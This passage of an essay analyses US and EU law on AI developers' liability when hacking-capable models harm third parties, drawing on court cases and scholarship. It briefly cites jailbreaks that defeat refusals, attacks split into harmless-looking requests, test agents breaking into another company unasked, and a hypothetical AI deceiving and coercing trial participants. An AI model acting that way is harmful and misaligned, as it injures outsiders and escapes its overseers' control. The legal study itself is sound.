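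The main weakness in this argument is that *Cox* is a copyright case, and the majority was reluctant to expand a form of liability that Congress had never written into the Copyright Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* expects the ruling to make it harder to hold online platforms, including AI companies, liable for their users' infringement. That is a much narrower prediction than one about cyberattacks. The opinion also stresses that internet providers have limited knowledge of how people use their services and cannot directly control it, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can often read an account's requests and the model's answers. Even if it did not know the attacker's name, a developer that could see an attack on a particular hospital and did nothing would be in a much worse position than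 Cox under Sotomayor's approach.

### Helping a criminal and being careless

All three rulings concern liability for helping with someone else's wrong. The patient in the hospital case would more naturally sue for negligence, which does not require showing that the developer wanted the attack to succeed. Negligence is also mostly governed by state law, and the Supreme Court did not decide what state courts should require of companies that release dangerous products.

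In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court said that the family's claim might have been stronger if an independent duty in tort had required the platforms to remove ISIS's posts. It found no such duty in the authorities the family cited, but accepted that one might exist in some situations. Even a breach of such a duty, it said, would not have turned the platforms' inaction into aiding and abetting. A developer can therefore have a strong defence to an accusation of complicity and still face an ordinary negligence claim over the same release.

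This seems to me the best reply to anyone who thinks the three cases settle the matter. It does not defeat the underlying view, though, because courts also limit negligence claims against ordinary businesses.

### Limited duties in ordinary commerce

In the *Restatement*'s example, car dealers need not check driving licences, even though a dealer who sells thousands of cars can be sure that some buyers will drive badly. Courts limit the duty for reasons other than a lack of foreseeability, and the Supreme Court's three opinions contain versions of most of these reasons.

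One reason for limiting liability is the number of possible claimants. A car dealer who owed a duty to everyone whom a customer might hit would in effect be insuring them all, much as Twitter would have been liable for every ISIS attack. Another is that sellers usually cannot tell dangerous customers from harmless ones, so any precaution strict enough to work would burden many honest people. Judges are also wary of writing rules for a whole industry. Jackson objected that Mexico's suit would turn courts into "common-law regulators" of guns, a job that Congress had reserved for legislatures. The state already tests and licenses drivers, so it would gain little by making car dealers check them again.

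The worry about unlimited claimants applies fully to AI, because one model can help attackers reach victims all over the world. The difficulty of telling customers apart applies much less to a developer that hosts its own model. Anthropic and OpenAI already screen requests, monitor accounts and vet some users, so a court that required them to do this competently would not be imposing a new burden. A developer can also close a user's account, whereas a gun manufacturer cannot disable a rifle after a distributor has sold it. Users of hacking tools don't need anything like a driving licence, so the developer may be the only one able to check them.

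The power to cut customers off is not decisive. Cox freely cut off customers who did not pay, but it still won because contributory copyright infringement requires intent. In a negligence case, however, a company's failure to take an easy precaution is evidence against it.

### What separated Backpage from FedEx

Prosecutors may be unable to prove that a company meant to help its customers commit crimes, even when it knew a great deal about those crimes. According to Just Security, prosecutors indicted FedEx in 2014 for its dealings with illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that the company kept shipping despite warnings from the federal drug and food safety agencies and Congress, even after it learned that pharmacy owners had been arrested and convicted. Its competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

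FedEx went to trial before Judge Charles Breyer, who reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove the company knew about the illegal drugs and intended them to be distributed illegally. He asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly but had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. The prosecutors then dropped the case.

In the Backpage prosecution, two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. The company had edited advertisements for prostitution and capped the number of reports it sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children. According to Just Security, three factors help explain the different outcomes.

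| Factor | Backpage | FedEx |
|---|---|---|
| How detailed the help was | Staff rewrote individual ads and kept lists of code words for prostitution | Delivered packages, without helping pharmacies evade the police |
| Whom the help served | Gave advice that was useful only for advertising illegal services | Gave the pharmacies the same service as other customers |
| How far the business was built around crime | Pursued prostitution ads after Craigslist closed its adult section | Pharmacy shipments were a small part of a legitimate delivery business |

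A large AI developer resembles FedEx on the last two factors. Most of its customers are law-abiding, and it does not design its business to attract hackers. The detail of the help is harder to classify. A jailbroken model might write code for one criminal's chosen target, which is more specific help than Backpage's staff gave. But the staff knew what they were editing, and their choices revealed what they wanted. Nobody at the developer chooses to write the criminal's code, so its detail is weak evidence of the company's intentions. Proof that managers had loosened the safeguards to keep criminal customers would be much stronger evidence.

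The Justice Department has taken a similar position. In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of its criminal division, said that developers of "neutral tools" should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent. He was talking about cryptocurrency software, but he described the law as technology neutral. Just Security infers that the department is unlikely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of intent.

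The FedEx case is a weak precedent for developers, because prosecutors dropped it without giving a reason and no court ruled that the company's conduct was lawful. UPS evidently took the risk of prosecution seriously enough to pay $40 million to avoid it. Even an acquittal would have settled only that FedEx was not criminally liable, and the patient in the hospital case does not have to prove that the developer committed a crime.

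### Withholding a model has victims too

A hospital's software supplier has to find a flaw before repairing it, which takes largely the same skill as a criminal needs to find it. If a developer withholds a model that could have found the flaw, the flaw remains until someone else finds it, perhaps an attacker using another company's model. The attack then harms a patient just as badly, but she will probably never learn that the withheld model could have prevented it, and she would have nobody to sue for withholding it. Courts therefore hear from people harmed by a release but almost never from people harmed by a delay.

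There is some evidence of the benefit. Anthropic reported in April 2026, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The patches Astra wrote during OpenAI's tests are a smaller example.

These are counts of flaws, and the number of attacks prevented could be much smaller. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the maintainer fixes it and users install the fix. The fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. Since models can turn known flaws into working attacks, a hospital that is slow to update may be worse off for a while.

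Anthropic also got its result while restricting access to the model, so the figure is good evidence for giving defenders access but much weaker evidence for giving it to everyone. Supporters of wider release can reply that a selective programme will miss most of the people who maintain software, including the small suppliers many clinics depend on. Blocking exploit creation also makes a public model less useful to security testers, who often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

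Suppose that releasing a model to the public would prevent 30 attacks on hospitals and cause 10, a net reduction of 20, while releasing it only to vetted users would prevent 25 and cause 2, a net reduction of 23. The developer would be right to say that its public release did more good than harm, but it could still be negligent for rejecting the better option. If vetted access would prevent only 15 attacks and still cause 2, the net reduction would fall to 13, and public release would be the more careful choice. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for any real model.

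The dual-use argument is therefore strongest against the claim that a dangerous test result is enough to show that a release was careless, because the same result is evidence that the model could both do and prevent a lot of harm. The argument is much weaker when the developer left out a safeguard that defenders would hardly have noticed.

### Whether liability belongs to applications and users

Many people in the AI industry would hold those who build and use applications responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought lawmakers should regulate what people build with the motor rather than the motor itself.

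A company that builds a product for a particular purpose knows who will use it and what could go wrong, and can choose safeguards that fit. Just Security distinguishes creators, who train models, from integrators, who build other people's models into their own services. A bank that uses someone else's model in its customer-service chatbot is an integrator. It decides what the chatbot can see and do, and is usually better placed than the model's creator to stop the chatbot from revealing customers' account details.

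Hacking often does not fit that pattern, because there may be no application company between the developer and the criminal. For instance, the extortionist Anthropic reported in August 2025 used Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. Just Security calls a company in this position an operator as well as a creator, because it runs the service and can monitor and control how people use it. A motor manufacturer cannot see what its customers are building to the same extent. Putting all the liability on the user would also often leave the hospital without compensation.

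Ng's comparison fits open-weight models better, because the original developer usually cannot see how others use them. But for the same reason, a rule that requires specific knowledge would rarely apply to that developer, however dangerous the model. The developer's last real chance to take care is when it decides whether to publish the weights, and at that point test results and experience with earlier models may be all the knowledge it will ever have.

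## The case for liability that does not turn on what the developer knew

The patient in the hospital case needs compensation whether or not the developer could have predicted the attack. Some scholars and campaigners therefore think liability should not depend on what the developer knew. They would base it on how dangerous the activity is, what the model did, or whether the company can prove it took enough care. Gabriel Weil's proposal goes furthest. It would make frontier developers, which build the most advanced models, pay for the harm those models cause no matter how careful the developers were.

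### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

US tort law already imposes liability without fault for a few activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Someone hit by flying rubble can recover damages from the blaster without showing that the blaster did anything wrong.

Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The defendant's state of mind is not part of the test. A developer's published findings would still help to show that the risk is foreseeable and highly significant.

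Weil thinks training and deploying frontier models clearly meets the common-usage condition, because it takes enormous computing resources. He believes it meets the risk condition too, but expects others to dispute this. He concedes that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", so he is asking courts or legislatures to extend the law.

Anthropic and OpenAI have conceded that their safeguards cannot stop all misuse, which supports his argument on the risk condition. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, makes a similar argument about the attack on Hugging Face. He acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for risks of injury and property damage. The patient's injury would qualify, but the hospital's lost income might not.

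Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's highest court required that the danger come from the activity itself, not from improper use. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is using it improperly. The doctrine fits better when a model attacks an outside company during its developer's own tests, since nobody has misused the model.

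Ramakrishnan also expects the common-usage condition to get harder to satisfy as more companies build models that can hack. The outcome may depend largely on whether a court counts the few developers or the many users.

A legislature could avoid these obstacles by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would do that for developing, training and releasing frontier models. Developers would pay regardless of fault, but only for catastrophic harm:

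- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

For five years after an open-weight release, the bill would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or of models derived from it. It would exempt unaffiliated businesses that only deploy someone else's model.

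A cyberattack on one hospital would qualify only if a court considered it a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, so most victims of ordinary hacking would still have to prove negligence. The bill also covers only models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A developer's test results could therefore help show that it applies, but a developer that had never run the tests would be just as liable.

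### Why Weil thinks negligence is not enough

Weil gives an example close to the hospital case. A developer does all the standard safety training and testing, and someone then jailbreaks the model and uses it to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability because it took every established precaution, even if its engineers knew the guardrails were unlikely to hold. If he is right, proving what the developer knew would not help the victim much. Ramakrishnan predicts the opposite and thinks a jury could fault the release itself.

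A claimant in a negligence case must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. If the developer skipped a round of tests, she has to prove that the tests would have exposed the weakness and led the developer to change the release. Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will often make that impossible.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury could infer that the negligence caused it. He also speculates that without a finding of carelessness, judges might become stricter about causation.

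Negligence rewards a company for adopting established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Weil also argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has an incentive to look for better methods. He adds in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that outsiders like the hospital particularly need this protection because they are not customers who can take their business elsewhere. Strict liability also doesn't require experts to agree in advance on how large the risk is.

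### Paying for all the harm but collecting only some of the benefit

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a user asks for code that an attacker could use, but probably wants it for something harmless. A developer that must pay for any misuse has a strong reason to refuse, and with a hacking model, the users it refused would include the hospital's own security staff. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if supplying the code had been unjustified.

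Weil would deal with the wider benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes. In his view, excusing developers from liability for part of the harm they cause is a poorly targeted subsidy. Ramakrishnan replies that a grant to the company does not change its incentive to refuse a particular request. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of request would, and no legislature is likely to create one.

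Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger than Weil's when a developer can't tell defenders from attackers. When a developer can tell them apart, for example by vetting users, liability would push it to do so, as Weil expects, and would harm defenders less.

A general rule of strict liability would also reach cases where the developer did nothing objectionable. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases, and it misdiagnoses a patient. He finds it hard to believe that a court would make the original developer pay.

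Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would exclude that case, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. One model might attack critical infrastructure on its own, another might find flaws in sophisticated code, and a third might find flaws only in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, which a negligence court would consider anyway. Courts could use the developers' own capability thresholds, but developers set those thresholds and can change them.

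In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) would decide whether to apply strict liability one use at a time, according to what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not apply it to AI financial advice, because the remaining risk is that markets fall, which the adviser can't control and nobody can insure. Hacking only partly meets his criteria. A developer that hosts its model can do a lot to reduce the risk, but one flaw in widely used software could harm thousands of people at once, and losses that occur together are hard to insure.

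### When the developer cannot pay

Some harms would bankrupt any developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion and is considerably more profitable. If the developer is worth, say, $500 billion, it can lose at most that amount under strict liability, so its expected liability is $5 billion either way.

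| Release | Expected harm to others | Developer's own expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 1% of $1 trillion = $10 billion | 1% of $500 billion = $5 billion |
| Riskier | 1% of $5 trillion = $50 billion | 1% of $500 billion = $5 billion |

The riskier release adds $40 billion of expected harm but costs the developer nothing extra, because a developer can't lose more than everything it has. A developer that cared only about money would choose the riskier release.

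Under negligence, the safer release has some value to the developer, because a jury might decide that the developer had been careful and let it keep its assets. If the safer release raised the chance of that verdict by 20 percentage points, it would be worth $1 billion (20% of $5 billion). The developer would still choose the riskier release if that earned over $1 billion more. Negligence therefore reduces the problem but does not solve it, and Ramakrishnan himself concludes that risks on this scale require regulation before any harm occurs.

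Weil agrees that ordinary damages can't deter a harm too large for anyone to pay for. He would award punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $2 billion. Each of the 100 would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so the company would pay for the full $2 billion of risk.

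Weil acknowledges that current law does not support his position. He thinks most claimants could not prove malice or recklessness, and courts are wary of awards that are a high multiple of the compensation (200 times in his example). State courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but the resistance to high multiples comes partly from the US Constitution, which they can't change.

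The scheme also depends on how often near misses happen. If the largest award a developer could pay were $10 billion, and there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the awards could total $10 trillion. With only 10 near misses, they would total $100 billion, too little to deter a trillion-dollar harm. Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents and leave the larger danger alone. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk, which any jury would find hard to judge.

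He would also require developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers can make companies safer, but only if their monitoring outweighs the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks and a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. Trout would not let a developer satisfy the mandate solely with an insurer of its own.

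Trout and Weil disagree about whether to cap the developer's liability. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict but limited liability that falls on the developer alone, modeled on nuclear power. Trout argues that a cap keeps the risk insurable, and that very large exposure would make developers do less without making them more careful. Weil rejects the nuclear model because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants developers to do less when an AI model's risks exceed its benefits.

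### Inferring carelessness from what the model did

Ramakrishnan's own proposal keeps negligence but makes it easier to prove. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, that would be enough evidence of carelessness to put the case before a jury, which could find for the claimant without expert testimony. Courts already do something similar under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, and a stronger version of the proposal would require it to prove this.

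He suggests defining a malfunction either as conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear expectation of safety held by users or other people. Under the rule, claimants would not need to find an expert willing to testify, which may be difficult because many of the best-qualified people have worked for the large developers or depend on them for access to models.

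The malfunction rule suits the Hugging Face attack well, because the agents broke into another company without being asked to. It suits the hospital case less well. The patient could argue that the model's refusals had malfunctioned if the criminal openly asked for an attack on a hospital and the model complied. But if he split the work into harmless-looking requests, the model may have behaved exactly as its designers intended.

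Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would go further by making developers liable in some cases without proof of carelessness. It would apply when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct. The bill would not help the patient, because the criminal intended the attack.

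### A crime of failing to prevent harm

All these proposals concern compensation. Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that damages move money between two parties but do not condemn what the company did. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI after the attack but partnered with it to repair the damage. A criminal court could also order a company to withdraw a model or rebuild its compliance programme under supervision.

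Slabe bases his proposed offence on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, prosecutors must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

For AI, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the company had developed the system and deployed it, even if only internally. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm. Slabe describes this as in substance a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove it was not negligent.

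In the hospital case, prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the developer knew about the attacker. The company would have to explain why nobody read the alert about his account, and leaving a known jailbreak unfixed would probably defeat its defence. Its knowledge would still matter, because it would have to prove that it had acted on what it knew.

Slabe cites as precedents two US Supreme Court decisions that upheld convictions of company officers for what their employees had done. The defendant in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) ran a company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a supermarket chain was held responsible for a rodent-infested warehouse, although he said he had delegated the problem to dependable subordinates. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the officers had taken part in the violations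 or known of them, but an officer who had been powerless to prevent a violation had a defence.

The two cases offer only limited support because they concerned individual officers and the penalties were light (Park was fined $250). Slabe accepts that the Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. A more recent federal law makes it a crime for a financial institution to fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, but only if the failure is willful, so liability still depends on the company's state of mind.

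This is also why he would not make the offence strict. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation and deter useful work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out an argument for strict criminal liability in UK law when AI agents cause society-wide harm, by analogy with chemical manufacturers that pollute waterways. It also acknowledges the objection that safety researchers are already trying to prevent jailbreaks.

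The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would adapt existing law rather than create a new offence. In the United States, a company is criminally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. Diamantis would treat an AI system like an employee if the company controls it and benefits from what it does. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt. He also thinks courts would struggle to find a guilty mind, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of harmful conduct.

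Diamantis's approach applies more naturally to a model that its developer uses internally than to the hospital attack. A criminal who jailbreaks a model is using it for his own benefit, so it would be odd to call the attack part of the developer's business.

### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already adopted liability without proof of fault for defective software, in a new Product Liability Directive that applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that the directive covers general-purpose AI models as software, whether or not customers pay for them. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could matter for some open-weight releases. Injured people can claim for death, physical injury,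 medically recognised psychological harm and property damage. Only individuals can claim, so the law could help the patient but not the hospital.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. According to CMS, a court may find a model defective if the developer's own adversarial testing showed that it produced malicious output and the developer could foresee consumers using it to produce such output. Breaking into a hospital is hard to call reasonable misuse, so the patient would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a model's safeguards to hold against criminals.

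The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

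The directive also gives companies a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a court would consider the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time rather than what the company itself knew. Avoiding an available test would therefore not help a developer claim the defence, even if its avoidance fell short of willful blindness in an American court.

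A developer's own findings can defeat this defence. If its testers had discovered before launch that a certain prompt bypassed the model's refusals, the developer could not claim that the weakness was undiscoverable. The same would be true if outsiders had published the prompt and the developer had missed it. A finding that the model can hack is less damaging, because it shows only that the ability was discoverable. The claimant would still have to show that the model was defective when released with those safeguards.

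The defence is most plausible for a new kind of jailbreak that nobody could have found at launch. Even then, a developer that hosts its model may not be able to rely on what was known at launch, because knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product also counts.

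## Whose knowledge counts and how specific it must be

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm regardless of what it knew. Negligence and aiding and abetting both depend on knowledge in some way, and the first difference between them is how specific that knowledge must be. A developer can be certain that some criminals will misuse its model and still know nothing about a particular attack on a hospital. Courts have dealt with this problem in cases about websites, whose owners may know that many users sell fakes or post pirated videos without knowing which users do.

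### Counterfeit jewellery on eBay

The jeweller Tiffany bought samples of "Tiffany" silver on eBay in 2004 and 2005 and found that about three-quarters were counterfeit. A trial judge thought the surveys were flawed but accepted that a significant portion of the "Tiffany" silver on the site was fake and that eBay had general notice of the problem.

Tiffany sued eBay for contributory trademark infringement, which means culpably helping someone else infringe. A company can be liable if it keeps supplying its product "to one whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Tiffany argued that everything eBay knew, taken together, put it on notice of a substantial problem it had to fix. People make much the same argument when they say a developer's test results put it on notice of harm.

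In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York rejected Tiffany's argument, holding that eBay could be liable only if it had "contemporary knowledge of which particular listings" were infringing. The judges read the words "to one whom" in the legal test as referring to identified sellers, and Tiffany's letters and surveys had not identified any. eBay removed listings that Tiffany reported within 24 hours of the report and suspended repeat offenders.

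The court added that if eBay had reason to suspect counterfeiting and had intentionally shielded itself from finding the listings or the sellers, a court might well have treated it as knowing about them. But eBay was spending up to $20 million a year on trust and safety, and its automated "fraud engine" used about 90 keywords to help find fake Tiffany goods. Stanford CIS (2008) reported that the trial judge had also refused to define willful blindness more broadly because that would have turned a test of specific knowledge into one of general knowledge.

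General knowledge mattered in *Tiffany*, but only because it meant eBay was not allowed to avoid learning the specifics. The court's standard, "reason to suspect," is lower than the one the Supreme Court set a year later in *Global-Tech*, which required a defendant to believe there was a high probability that a fact existed.

Two of the court's reasons apply less well to AI. The judges thought eBay had a commercial incentive to remove fakes because cheated buyers complain and may leave, but a hospital under attack is usually not the developer's customer. The trial judge also found that eBay never saw the jewellery and often could not have recognised a fake, whereas a developer that hosts its model can read each account's requests and the model's output.

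### YouTube's emails

Two years later, the same court, the Second Circuit, decided a similar case about some 79,000 video clips. *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012) concerned a "safe harbor" in US copyright law that protects a website from liability for what its users upload. The website loses that protection if it knows that material is infringing, or knows of facts that make this obvious, and does not promptly remove it.

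YouTube's staff had estimated that 75–80% of its streams contained copyrighted material. Google's financial adviser thought that over 60% of the content was premium copyrighted material and that only a tenth of this was authorised, which implies that at least 54% of the site's content was pirated. The court held that such estimates were not enough on their own, because YouTube's duty was to remove infringing clips and it could do that only if it knew which clips they were.

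The founders' emails were more damaging. When one founder wanted to reject some Bud Light commercials, another asked to leave them up because "another week or two can't hurt". A third wrote a report naming television shows with episodes on the site and calling such content "blatantly illegal". The court thought a jury could infer knowledge of particular clips from these messages, and sent the case back for the trial judge to check whether the lawsuit covered those clips.

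The appeals court also held that willful blindness can prove knowledge of specific infringements, although the statute says websites need not monitor their users. The trial judge then ruled for YouTube again, finding neither specific knowledge nor willful blindness, according to Midpage's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube*.

Finlay-Hunt's *Who's Leading the Blind?* criticises the appeals court for not making clear how willful blindness fits with the requirement of specific knowledge. Copyright owners often argue that a website was willfully blind to infringement in general, but the statute requires knowledge of specific infringements. One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the company thought it highly probable that a particular clip was infringing and then avoided checking it. If half the videos on a site are pirated, its owners have some reason to suspect any one of them, but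 an AI developer with millions of users, nearly all of them honest, has almost no reason to suspect any one account until something draws attention to it. General knowledge of misuse is therefore even weaker evidence against an AI developer than it was against eBay or YouTube.

### What specific knowledge is needed for

Neither ruling binds a court hearing a hacking case, and *Cox* has since narrowed copyright liability further. According to TechSpot, Justice Sotomayor objected that the decision in *Cox* removes the incentive Congress created for providers to act against piracy.

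The reasoning in the two older cases is still useful because it makes the knowledge a company needs depend on what the company is supposed to do. eBay and YouTube had to remove particular items, so they had to know which ones. A developer can't ban a criminal's account without knowing which account it is, but it can fix a jailbreak without knowing who will use it, and it can decide to restrict a model before anyone has an account.

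Much of the disagreement over knowledge is therefore about the developer's duty. If its only duty is to stop serving people it knows to be criminals, liability requires specific knowledge. If it must also take care in how it releases a model, knowing about the capability and the weaknesses in the safeguards can be enough. Negligence law generally recognises the second duty, although courts sometimes limit it for ordinary businesses.

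### How a company comes to know something

*Operational Agency* describes two ways courts attribute wrongdoing to companies. One holds a company responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, and the other attributes the intent of senior officials to the company. Under the first, broader approach, if a test team finds a reliable jailbreak and never tells the executives, courts would ordinarily still attribute the team's knowledge to the company.

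The executives' ignorance can still affect punitive damages. California's civil code allows these against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or approved the conduct. A claimant there would have to show that the finding reached someone at that level, or that the person who chose to ignore it was senior enough to count as a managing agent.

Deciding what a company knows is harder when no single employee knows enough. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 to the government but didn't report these.

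The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, and two others knew the remaining parts, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. On appeal, the bank objected that the instruction punished it for poor internal communication. The First Circuit called it "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide knowledge among their staff.

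Under the ruling, prosecutors still had to prove that the bank broke the law willfully, either because an employee did so or because of "flagrant organizational indifference". They also had direct evidence from a former teller, who testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

The D.C. Circuit refused to pool employees' knowledge in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a fraud case. The company (SAIC) had promised to advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling contaminated materials without conflicts of interest, but it also worked for businesses with a stake in that recycling. The trial judge had let the jury combine what all of SAIC's employees knew.

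The appeals court threw out the fraud judgment because the jury could have found that SAIC knew of the conflicts even if no employee had known all the relevant facts and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court called this negligence or mistake "by another name". It added that a company whose structure prevented it from learning the truth might still be liable, because the fraud statute counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge.

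Suppose that three employees of the developer in the hospital case each know one fact, but nobody puts the facts together. An engineer knows that a certain trick defeats the model's refusals. A support worker has read a complaint about an account that uses the trick. An analyst has noticed that the same account is sending traffic to a hospital's network.

A jury might find that the developer knew about the attack under the First Circuit's approach, but under the D.C. Circuit's it could do so only if the company had acted recklessly or had kept the teams apart to avoid finding out. The patient could sue for negligence without relying on either approach, by arguing that a careful company would have connected the facts. The dispute over collective knowledge therefore matters mostly for crimes and for civil claims that require knowledge.

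Both courts considered what people knew. Software now does much of a developer's monitoring. An alert that nobody has read does not clearly count as any employee's knowledge, but it may still give the company reason to know.

### Five release decisions

No court has yet applied these rules to the release of a model that can hack. The answers in the table are inferences from the older cases, and they assume that negligence law imposes some duty on the developer.

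| The developer's decision | What it knows | Does willful blindness fit? | Likely fault | Claims that could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a high test result and releases with safeguards | The capability, but no particular attack | Adds little, because the developer looked | None if the safeguards were reasonable; otherwise negligence | Negligence, product liability |
| Sees warning signs and cancels the test | Only that the capability is likely | Best fit, if it cancelled to avoid knowing | Willful blindness; recklessness or negligence if it had another reason | Negligence, fraud if it misled anyone, possibly punitive damages |
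| Learns that its safeguards fail and releases anyway | The weakness | Adds little, because it has actual knowledge | Recklessness if the weakness was serious and fixable; otherwise usually negligence | Negligence, product liability, possibly punitive damages |
| Hears that an account is attacking someone and keeps serving it | The attack, if staff confirm it | Fits if the developer refuses to look | Actual knowledge or willful blindness; negligence if nobody reads the report | Negligence, possibly punitive damages or aiding and abetting |
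| Releases a new model after repeated misuse of earlier ones | The past misuse | Adds little, because future misuse is a prediction | Negligence; recklessness if it left a known weakness in place | Negligence, possibly punitive damages |

### Releasing with a published warning and safeguards

This is the original hospital case. The company has actual knowledge of the capability but knows nothing about the attacker, and willful blindness adds nothing to that knowledge.

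Whether a court requires specific knowledge or treats the test result as notice matters here only if the safeguards were too weak. In that case, a court would excuse the developer under the first approach but could find it negligent under the second. The second approach is closer to ordinary negligence law. Offering the same model to everyone would fall well short of aiding and abetting under *Taamneh*.

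### Cancelling a worrying test

An executive who forbids a test so that the company can keep saying it has no evidence of a dangerous capability comes close to willful blindness, but it can be hard to prove that she thought it highly probable that the model had the capability. This is easier to prove if she cancels a test after its first runs suggest that the model can take control of hospital equipment.

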